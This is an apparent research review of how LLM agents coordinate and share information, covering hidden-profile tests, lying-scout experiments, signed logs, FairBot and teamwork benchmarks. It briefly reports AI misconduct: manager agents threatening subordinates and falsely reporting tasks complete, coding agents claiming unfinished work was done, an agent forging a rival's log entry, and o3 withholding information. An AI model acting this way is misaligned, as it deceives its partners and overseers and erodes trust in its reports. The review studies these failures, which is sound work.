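Agents can report their conclusions accurately and still leave out facts their partners need. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. Chu and Shen (2026) point out in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* that if the agents exchange only their estimates of whether the delivery was right, both will report 50% whatever they saw. If they exchange the connector types, they can tell whether the delivery was right. This is the same as the two-bit task, except that each agent sends a conclusion instead of its bit.

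For some tasks, agents need to share only their conclusions. Suppose two agents each read a different sensor to check whether a machine is faulty. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the machine is as likely to be faulty as not. If both sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% chance of one. A third agent can multiply the odds, $(0.7/0.3)^2 \approx 5.4$, and conclude that the chance is about 84%, the same answer it would get from the raw readings.

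Chu and Shen tested both kinds of task with two sizes of Qwen3.5. On the sensor task, the combined estimates were exactly right. On orders that had to match in connector, capacity and temperature, the combined estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications got all 60 right. The agents' individual estimates were correct, so the loss came entirely from reporting estimates instead of facts. A fair test of whether reports are sufficient must therefore supply the facts.

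### Gathering the data and still getting it wrong

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, split the data for a calculation equally among 2 to 100 agents. Every agent has to submit the complete answer. There are 30 tasks, and agents communicate by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. With three open models, this makes 1,620 experiments. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 36.9% of its agents submitting the right answer on average, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. These are DeepSeek's results by type of task:

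| What the task needs | Example | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result from each agent | Finding the largest number | 85% | 69% | 41% |
| Results passed between neighbours | Running totals | 62% | 28% | 14% |
| Data from every agent to every other | Sorting all the numbers | 36% | 10% | 0% |

Some of the decline comes from the total amount of data, which grows with the team, rather than from coordination. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data solved 97% of the easiest tasks at the smallest size and 20% at the largest. But teams did worse than the single agent at every size. With ten agents' worth of data, one agent solved 60% of the hardest tasks, while ten agents solved 9%. The exact loss is uncertain because the paper gives two different averages for pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents, 34% and about 62%.

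Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but often fail to combine what they have gathered. The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, for example, 20 DeepSeek agents sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0, which is an efficient way to find it.

Their breakdown of about 300 runs supports only part of that conclusion. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer too early. One agent answered 208 instead of 114 after hearing from 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents ended with different answers. Only 29% had the failure most relevant here, in which an agent received all the data but still calculated wrongly, for example by submitting 619 instead of 620. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Liu and colleagues also cite nearly correct answers as evidence that agents had enough information, but an agent can get close to the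 right total without having all the numbers.

A complete report can be harder to use than a short answer to a question. Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a compressed table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and asked it for one of them. With a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, the model got 3 of 25 answers wrong, even though it had received the whole table. It got all 25 right when they raised the limit to 32,768. It also got all 25 right with the shorter limit when the agent with the question asked for the entry it needed, so that its partner could send only that entry.

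### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups of people have trouble with distributed information too. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a decision in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and facts that only one member knows favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found groups spent much more time on the facts they had in common than on those they didn't, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

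Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that both towns have supplies or shelter. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, though not the driveway. Each agent has one more fact:

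- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that they have different information. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

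Anthropic ran a similar test 400 times per model, in which groups of four Claude agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36%, even though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The weaker groups did worse than chance (50%) because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option.

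These failures could happen because agents don't mention their private facts, or because other agents hear those facts and don't change their minds. Anthropic doesn't report which happened more often. Li and colleagues tested this by making every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So these agents could combine the facts, but they hadn't shared them all. Instructing GPT-4.1 to share everything worked less well, with 47% accuracy on three tasks.

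With GPT-4.1, a short procedure did nearly as well as forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence and voted. Accuracy reached 80%, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

Hidden profiles are therefore better evidence that reports are sufficient than that they aren't, at least when the decision depends on a dozen facts and everyone wants the right answer. Silo-Bench's sorting tasks require a long calculation over much more data, so agents can make more mistakes after they receive the facts.

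### Dinner for four

A message can also arrive too late to matter. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a scarce resource, such as a food budget, a clinic's calendar or a compute allowance. Most of the scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. The baseline is a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users.

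In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a $92 budget. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease. In his notes, he asks his agent not to spend the team's money on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two gluten-free sides are enough. With his sides at $15.40, the order comes to $91.90 and everyone eats properly. But only the agent that opened the order can submit it, and that agent may not have read Darius's notes.

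Across 25 scenarios like this, the agent that completed the order or booking had been sent the relevant request in 94–99% of cases, depending on the model. But the request was in the agent's context, the text the model processes, in only 47–67% of cases. The software delivered messages when an agent was idle, so a busy agent could place the order before seeing them. Teams honoured the request in 56–68% of cases when the agent had it in context and in 19–36% when it didn't.

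Paliskara and colleagues then made several changes and reran episodes in which teams of Claude agents had failed. The table shows the share of reruns that honoured the request.

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
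| The same block, plus notes on the order and sign-off from every user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failures disappeared in plain reruns, so chance played a large part. Blocking the order still added about 28 points over those reruns for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Written rules were less effective. In new runs with rules to consult everybody and not to order too early, Opus 5 teams honoured 58% of requests, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams honoured 61%, up from 37%. The coordinators honoured 88% and 75%, respectively.

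Teams failed to honour the user's request at least about a third of the time, even when the ordering agent had it in context. In most episodes, at least one agent also made a change that contradicted the request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for.

The clinic scenarios show more clearly that agents can fail to act on facts they have. Agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents often missed the deadline. In 57% of those cases, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action. It often booked a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. The team's success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to find a same-day slot, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the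 call. The coordinator scored 84.3% without those instructions.

Forcing agents to read everything would take a lot of computation in a large team, and many messages aren't worth reading. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) let coding agents message one another while they worked. Most messages went to the lead agent and repeated results it would receive anyway. Scores for the two stronger models stayed about the same, and the weakest model's teams lost 4.4–7.1 points. Blocking one irreversible action, such as placing an order, until an agent has read its messages ensures that it reads them when missing one would do the most damage.

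### One scout who lies

So far the reports have been true. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent has to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. It relies on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody warns the agent, but the scouts' areas overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts the others.

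Anthropic compared the agent's decisions with two simple policies. One trusts everyone and averages all the reports. The other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose two honest scouts put the speed on a road at 20 miles per hour and the liar puts it at 80. The first policy would estimate 40, while the second would estimate 20 and also ignore the liar from then on. A listener's score can be expressed as the share of the gap between the policies that it recovers:

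$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{score when trusting everyone}}{\text{score with the liar excluded} - \text{score when trusting everyone}}.$$

Newer models closed more of the gap. In the routing task, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time no matter how often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent.

Making agents more sceptical of every claim wouldn't help. As Anthropic notes, agents that trust too easily do badly on the lying-scout test, while groups that dismiss information from a single member do badly on the hidden-profile test. An agent that discounted every claim made by only one partner would catch more liars, but it would also ignore the warning about the dam. To do well on both tests, agents have to judge each source and look for ways to check what it reports.

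Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, combined the two problems. Five agents each saw part of a story in which people move an object, and had to work out where it ended up. Together, their observations were enough to determine a single answer. When everyone was honest, most of the other four agents agreed on the right place in 72.5% of runs. When an agent who had seen the final move lied about it, that fell to 14.2%. Of the models tested, Grok 4.5 did best when the witness was honest and worst when the witness lied. Honest agents kept repeating the false report even after the liar had left the discussion. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on a wrong answer, but no more likely to find the right one.

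False information can also stay in a shared record without affecting the first answer. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tested teams on medical and disaster-response questions and gave one agent misleading evidence. On average, teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the bad source only 14.3% of the time. The false facts often went unnoticed because the question didn't depend on them. When Wan and colleagues used records that still contained errors to write broader treatment plans, 43% of the plans conflicted with ones based on the true facts. Checking each recorded fact against trusted evidence before answering improved both the records and the answers.

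Stale entries cause similar problems even when no agent lies. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in the AI Village, a project where models work together, can adopt another agent's error, record it and base decisions on it.

### How accurately do models report on themselves?

A model can give a false report without intending to deceive anyone. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning matched what had influenced them by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The exact rates for these older models may not apply to current ones, but the result shows why an agent shouldn't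 treat a partner's explanation as a record of how it reached its decision.

Agents can also make unsupported claims about people and false claims about progress. In the dinner and travel scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made at least one claim about a person that their information didn't support in 58% of episodes with Opus 5 teams and 53% with Sonnet 5 teams. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including those from its own teams, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones. *coercion and deception in ai to ai management* tested what an agent in charge does when a subordinate refuses a task. Managers built on Grok and Gemini threatened the subordinate and then falsely reported that the task was complete, while those built on Anthropic's models did neither. In CooperBench, the coding agents that broke their promises also reported work as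 finished when part of it was missing.

Developers may be able to train models to report on themselves more accurately. In April 2026, Anthropic described introspection adapters, small additions that train a model to describe behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. The adapters also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. A partner could learn about an agent's general habits from such a report, but not whether the agent had booked a flight that morning.

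### Checks that replace trust

An agent doesn't have to trust a report if it can check the result. It can run tests on code, for example, or confirm a flight with the airline. Some checks work even when the agents have never met and have reason to mislead each other.

A signed log shows who wrote each entry. Each agent signs its entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, then anyone can detect a change to an old entry, because the entry will no longer match its hash. Signatures would have stopped one agent on Anthropic's shared server from passing off a log entry as a rival's. But an agent can still sign a false statement, so a receipt signed by the airline is better evidence of a booking than a message signed by the agent that was supposed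 to make it.

Agents can also commit to a choice before revealing it. Suppose two agents are bidding for time on a server, and each would change its bid if it saw the other's first. An agent picks its bid $v$ and a long random number $r$, and publishes

$$c = H(v \,\Vert\, r),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\Vert$ joins the two values. The other agent can't work out the bid from $c$. Once both have published a hash, each reveals $v$ and $r$, and the other recomputes the hash to check that the bid hasn't changed. This prevents an agent from switching its bid, but not from bidding more than its user can pay.

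The agents need a way to enforce commitments. A third party could hold a deposit and release it only when a test passes or a payment arrives. The creditor could then rely on a public commitment, in Singh's sense, without knowing what the debtor believes.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The result passes the cases tried. | Whether it works in other cases |
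| Signed log | Who made a statement, and that nobody has changed it | Whether the statement is true |
| Hash commitment | An agent chose before it saw the other's choice. | Whether it can carry out its choice |
| Deposit | Breaking the promise has a price. | Whether that price is high enough |

### When a true report isn't enough

As with the flooded job queue, agents with conflicting interests can fail to cooperate even if every report is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

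| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If player 1 truthfully reports that it will cooperate, player 2 still gains by defecting. So two players who care only about their own payoffs end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 2 each. Paliskara and colleagues' agents faced a milder version of this conflict when they shared a computing budget, because each served a user who wanted more of it.

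Knowing what the other player will do doesn't solve the problem, but knowing how its choice depends on yours can. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that plays on its behalf and can read the other program's source code. Consider this program:

1. Compare the other program's text with my own.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
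3. Otherwise, defect.

Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects unless the other player's program matches it. Each program finds a match, and both players earn 2. If either player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

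This program is fragile because it requires identical text. A single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Programs like this can also support many other outcomes, if each player gets at least what it could guarantee on its own, so the players still need some way to settle on one.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues showed how programs can cooperate without needing identical text. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

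Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation $\Box X$ means "there is a proof of $X$". If a standard formal system for arithmetic can prove $\Box X \rightarrow X$, meaning that $X$ is true if it has a proof, then it can prove $X$ itself.

Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second one does. The argument has four steps:

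1. By the way FairBot works, $A$ is true exactly when $\Box B$ is, and $B$ is true exactly when $\Box A$ is.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate, $\Box(A \wedge B)$. Then there is a proof of each part, so $\Box A$ and $\Box B$ are both true.
3. By step 1, $B$ and $A$ are then true as well. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
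4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $A \wedge B$. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do.

The two programs can be written in different languages, as long as each can reason about what the other does. If the formal system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It defects against the program that always cooperates, but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

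FairBot's search through all possible proofs could go on forever, so no real computer could run it as defined. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that versions with a limit on proof length can also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

### Why this doesn't carry over to neural networks

Two language-model agents could exchange their source code, but they would learn very little from it. The code mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers. What the model does depends on its billions of weights, the prompt and the rest of its context. A proof about FairBot's opponent can refer to a rule in the opponent's code, such as "cooperate if you find a proof that the other cooperates", but a trained network has no such rule written in its code. Even for much smaller networks, checking that a simple property holds for a range of inputs can be very hard. Guy Katz and colleagues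 proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of network.

An agent could instead run a copy of its partner to see what the partner does. But if the partner decides in the same way, it will run a copy of the first agent, which will run a copy of the partner, and so on. FairBot avoids this regress by reasoning about the other program without running it. An agent could also stop the regress by guessing, but a partner could exploit its wrong guesses. The partner might also behave differently when it recognises a test, or run a different model from the one it disclosed.

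Two agents could imitate Tennenholtz's comparison more easily, by comparing hashes to check that they have the same weights and instructions. But a match doesn't show that the model cooperates with its copies. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

A more practical option is to leave the final step to an ordinary program. Two agents that want to swap data for money could each deposit their side with a short program that completes the exchange only when it has received both. Each agent can read the program and predict what it will do, even if neither can predict the other agent. This protects the exchange, but the program can't determine whether the data is worth the price or stop either agent from misusing what it receives.

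## Can a more capable agent do without readable reports?

An agent that could predict its partner well would need fewer receipts, deposits and status messages. More capable models might do this by inferring a partner's aims from its actions or by guessing what a copy of themselves would do. They might also split a job into parts that barely depend on each other, or set up a shared record without being told to. None of these methods can supply a fact that an agent has no evidence about, so the need for reports depends largely on how often ordinary jobs require such facts.

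### What an agent can work out by watching

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of getting an agent to cooperate with teammates it has never met and has made no agreements with. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) credits Bowling and McCracken with introducing the problem in 2005 and Stone and colleagues with defining it formally in 2010. One common method starts with a list of teammate types and updates the probability of each as the teammate acts.

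Suppose a new teammate is equally likely to be a woodcutter or a miner. A woodcutter steps north, towards the trees, 90% of the time, and a miner does so 30% of the time. After $n$ steps north, the odds that the teammate is a woodcutter are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^n = 3^n.$$

After three steps the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%, and the observer can head for the quarry without any messages being exchanged. But if the trees and the quarry both lay to the north, each step would be equally likely from either type, and the observer would learn nothing until the teammate reached one of them.

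The method also needs the right list of types. The coding agents that mistook a predecessor's edits for failed attempts at their own assignment apparently didn't consider that the predecessor might have had a different job.

Agents should be able to predict each other more easily when they run the same model. Davidson and colleagues had pairs of agents solve mazes together, and the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents ran the same model. Similarity is less useful when agents need to make different choices. In one case, 18 agents all picked the same branch name.

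Capable agents may also start reporting without being asked. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave 13 models access to a message board. The prompt told each agent to predict its own mathematical functions accurately, and it mentioned the board without telling agents to use it. According to the paper, frontier agents communicated anyway. Such agents still depend on reports, even if they don't need to be told to write them.

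### What it has to be told

Watching another agent can't replace a report of what a maze's hidden cells contain. Davidson and colleagues gave two agents copies of the same 6 × 6 maze, with about half the cells in each copy hidden behind question marks. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, and both had to agree to every move. Walls filled about 30% of the maze, so if they were independent of one another, a route through four hidden cells would be open with probability $0.7^4$, or about 24%. More reasoning wouldn't tell an agent which hidden cells contained walls.

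The agents also needed a common way to name cells. In one run between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave coordinates as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't expose the mismatch, but a goal at (5,3) would have.

Unlike the players in Cat and Dog, these agents could agree on a code in a sentence of English, and stronger models did this better. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, giving its starting position and asking for the cells it couldn't see. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant. Davidson and colleagues scored each run by the share of the distance covered, $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ is the distance left at the end. Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1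 mini did.

The researchers then let o3 write the opening message and handed the rest of the conversation to a weaker model. That one message substantially raised the weaker model's score. Because o3 had seen only half the maze, it couldn't have given away the solution; its advantage here was that it wrote a clearer report. Bringing o3 in later helped less, partly because it tended to copy the style its partner had already set.

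### Removing the messages

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* tests more directly whether strong models can do without messages. In its simulated world, ALEM, a warrior, a forager and a miner play a nine-level survival game in which they gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others require one agent to finish, within a time limit, what another started.

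*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* scores ordinary and joint tasks separately, as a share of the maximum reward for each. The 13 language models averaged about 6% overall. These are some results from the hardest setting, where all three agents on a team ran the same model:

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Joint tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
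| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Small networks trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

The scores are low partly because there is so much to do. The human team had reached 22.1% when its two-hour session ended, after 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

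Without messages, Gemini's score on joint tasks fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. Agents could still make some inferences because the game shows them where their teammates are and how healthy they are. Gemini, the stronger model, lost 70% of its score and Gemma lost 57%, though Gemini should have lost less if ability could replace messages. In this test, messages were more valuable to the more capable model, but two models are too few for a general rule.

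This may be because Gemini coordinated timing in 35.7% of its messages, compared with 21.7% for Gemma. Timing matters when two agents have to strike the same rock at once. Gemini also relied on reasoning to write good messages. At the lowest reasoning setting, its average message shrank from 132 characters to 53, and its score on joint tasks fell to 9.7%.

Background knowledge couldn't replace specific information either. By default, agents receive the rules for joint tasks and a cue when a nearby target needs more than one agent. Without the rules and the cue, Gemma scored 0.7% on joint tasks, even with a full guide to the rest of the game.

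All six teams that mixed different models did worse on joint tasks than the average for the same models in uniform teams. The drop averaged 3.3 percentage points, although five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. A strong model evidently didn't make its teammates easier to work with. The drop could also mean that copies of the same model understand one another's messages better, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

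### When one agent can do the whole job

A capable agent can avoid the need for reports by working alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with the same total budget for reasoning. Using a team made almost no difference on average, but the effect varied enormously.

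In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In a Minecraft planning task, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% for teams of independent agents. Making a wall there meant looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. One team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

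Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a statistical model of performance. If $n$ stands for the number of agents and $P$ for the single agent's success rate, both on adjusted scales, the relevant terms are

$$0.040\,n - 0.236\,nP.$$

They cancel when $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which is a success rate of about 45%, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on programming and command-line tasks.

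The exact threshold is uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, add that the second coefficient is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks.

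Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where a simulated customer supplies information a little at a time. They ran six models through about 7,950 conversations. In the main analysis, teams scored 28 percentage points below single agents on average. Teams lost by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the rule predicted they would win. The results were inconclusive on whether teams fall further behind as models improve.

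The results may have been poor partly because the team's agents couldn't understand one another well. The lead agent planned changes to bookings and orders without seeing the descriptions of the tools that a second agent used to make them. The second agent carried out only about a quarter of the lead agent's instructions exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it.

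These studies support using a single agent when it can have everything it needs. They don't apply when the information belongs to different people or companies, or when the job is too large for one agent to finish in time. When a single agent already does well, there is less room for improvement, so a smaller gain from teamwork doesn't show that capable agents are worse at working together.

### Keeping out of one another's files

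Agents in large groups can also arrange the job so that they rarely affect one another. Anthropic saw this when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game. Each group used one of five Claude models and worked for 12 hours with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which the group could merge into the main version of the code.

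Anthropic measured how many pull requests the agents merged and how much they shared code. An agent's sharing score is the proportion of code by other agents in the files it works on, weighted towards the files where it wrote the most. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Its score is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

A score of zero means that the agent never touched a file that anyone else worked on.

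| Models | Pull requests | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Many conflicted, and agents abandoned them. | Agents worked on the same files. |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Agents merged most of them. | The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files. |
| Sonnet 5 | Agents merged most of them. | Agents shared files more than the other models that merged well. |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Telling agents which roles to take, or appointing one chief executive, made little difference.

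Keeping to separate files can count as coordination under Malone and Crowston's definition, because dividing the work is a way of managing dependencies. The workers who shared a machine by keeping to time slots did much the same. Separate files also greatly reduce what agents have to report. If 80 agents may edit any file, 3,160 pairs could interfere with each other. If each agent edits only its own files and uses code from three other agents, there are at most 240 connections to manage. The agents still have to know who owns each file and what its code requires.

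The separate parts also have to make a good whole, and there is little evidence that they did. All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, so better coordination might not have made them good. Anthropic doesn't report a game made by a single agent, which would have been a useful comparison. The merged pull requests show only that agents avoided conflicts in the code.

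This strategy fails when the work can't be divided. The two `groupby` settings had to go into the same line, so the agents couldn't have worked in separate files. Sonnet 5's results are more encouraging for such work. It was the newest of the five models, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, so greater general ability probably doesn't fully explain its results. Anthropic doesn't identify what changed.

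### Is coordination a separate skill?

Developers may not be able to solve coordination by waiting for better models. The strongest evidence that coordination doesn't simply improve with general ability comes from a game in which cooperating is easy. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among 10 agents. Each agent had two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send pieces freely and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Agents that asked for everything they needed and answered every request could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

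To find out why groups fell short, the researchers had software take over one side of the exchange. In one version, the software made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In another, it answered every request and the agents decided what to ask for. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
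|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini couldn't play the game well even with help, but o3 played nearly perfectly once it no longer had to share information. When reasoning in writing, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and it often treated information as something to trade, although agents gained nothing by holding it back.

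The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in the normal game, so a habit of withholding can't explain why its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. The automatic requests may have changed its behaviour.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's score and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The o3 result shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but the study can't show that capability makes no difference.

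ALEM gives clearer evidence because it measures both abilities in the same world. GPT-5.4 came second on ordinary tasks but did worse on joint ones than several much smaller models. It traded resources with its teammates more often than any other model did, so it wasn't ignoring them. But GPT-5.4 is an exception. Models that play better mostly coordinate better too. Across the 13 models, the correlation between ordinary and joint task scores in the hardest setting is about 0.71, or 0.94 without GPT-5.4.

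In ALEM, Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks when it played alone and 7.3% in a team on the hardest setting. Without the rules and cues for joint tasks, the team earned 10.1%. Some of the drop may therefore come from a change in priorities, since agents that know about joint tasks probably spend time on them instead of on ordinary ones.

In the mazes, half of the 32 models did almost perfectly when one agent had the whole map, but nearly all did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves. Some of the largest drops were in distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. A model that solves mazes well alone may therefore do worse with a partner. GPT-5 lost almost nothing, even on 10 × 10 mazes, but it was still exchanging messages, and without them it would have faced the same hidden walls as any other model.

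Newer models are another reason to expect improvement. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did far better on hidden profiles than earlier Claude models, and 1,000 agents organised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) rated models as teammates in 25,960 runs, including several models released since September. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 76.6 points, and its score rose to 82.2 with more reasoning effort. Extra reasoning made some older models worse at Cat and Dog, however. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 59.9, ahead of five closed models.

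The results in *AgentWorld* (2026) are less reassuring. Four smaller or older models succeeded on 50–100% of survival tasks but 0–50% of coordination tasks. The coordination tasks may have been harder, so this comparison is weaker evidence than ALEM's. Anthropic argues that making models more intelligent or aligning each one individually doesn't naturally produce coordination. It notes that agents currently have no reputation to lose or court to appeal to, and it wants developers to create training environments with social pressures and to redesign institutions for agents.

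The evidence suggests that general ability helps with coordination but doesn't guarantee the habits coordination requires. A model needs some skill to combine two maps or plan a joint attack, but it also has to answer requests, explain its terms and consider what its partner is trying to do. Some capable models don't reliably do these things. The institutions Anthropic has in mind wouldn't remove the need for reports either, since a reputation is itself a record of past behaviour that others can read.

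### Training agents together

Developers could teach these habits by training agents in teams, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that they will. Many systems at the time relied on prompts that fixed each agent's role and even how many agents to start. Epoch AI expects models to learn these decisions through trial and error, much as training made it unnecessary to tell models to think step by step. The forecast doesn't include results from such training. Epoch AI cites a research system in which several Claude agents did 90.2% better than one, but also used 3.75 times as many tokens.

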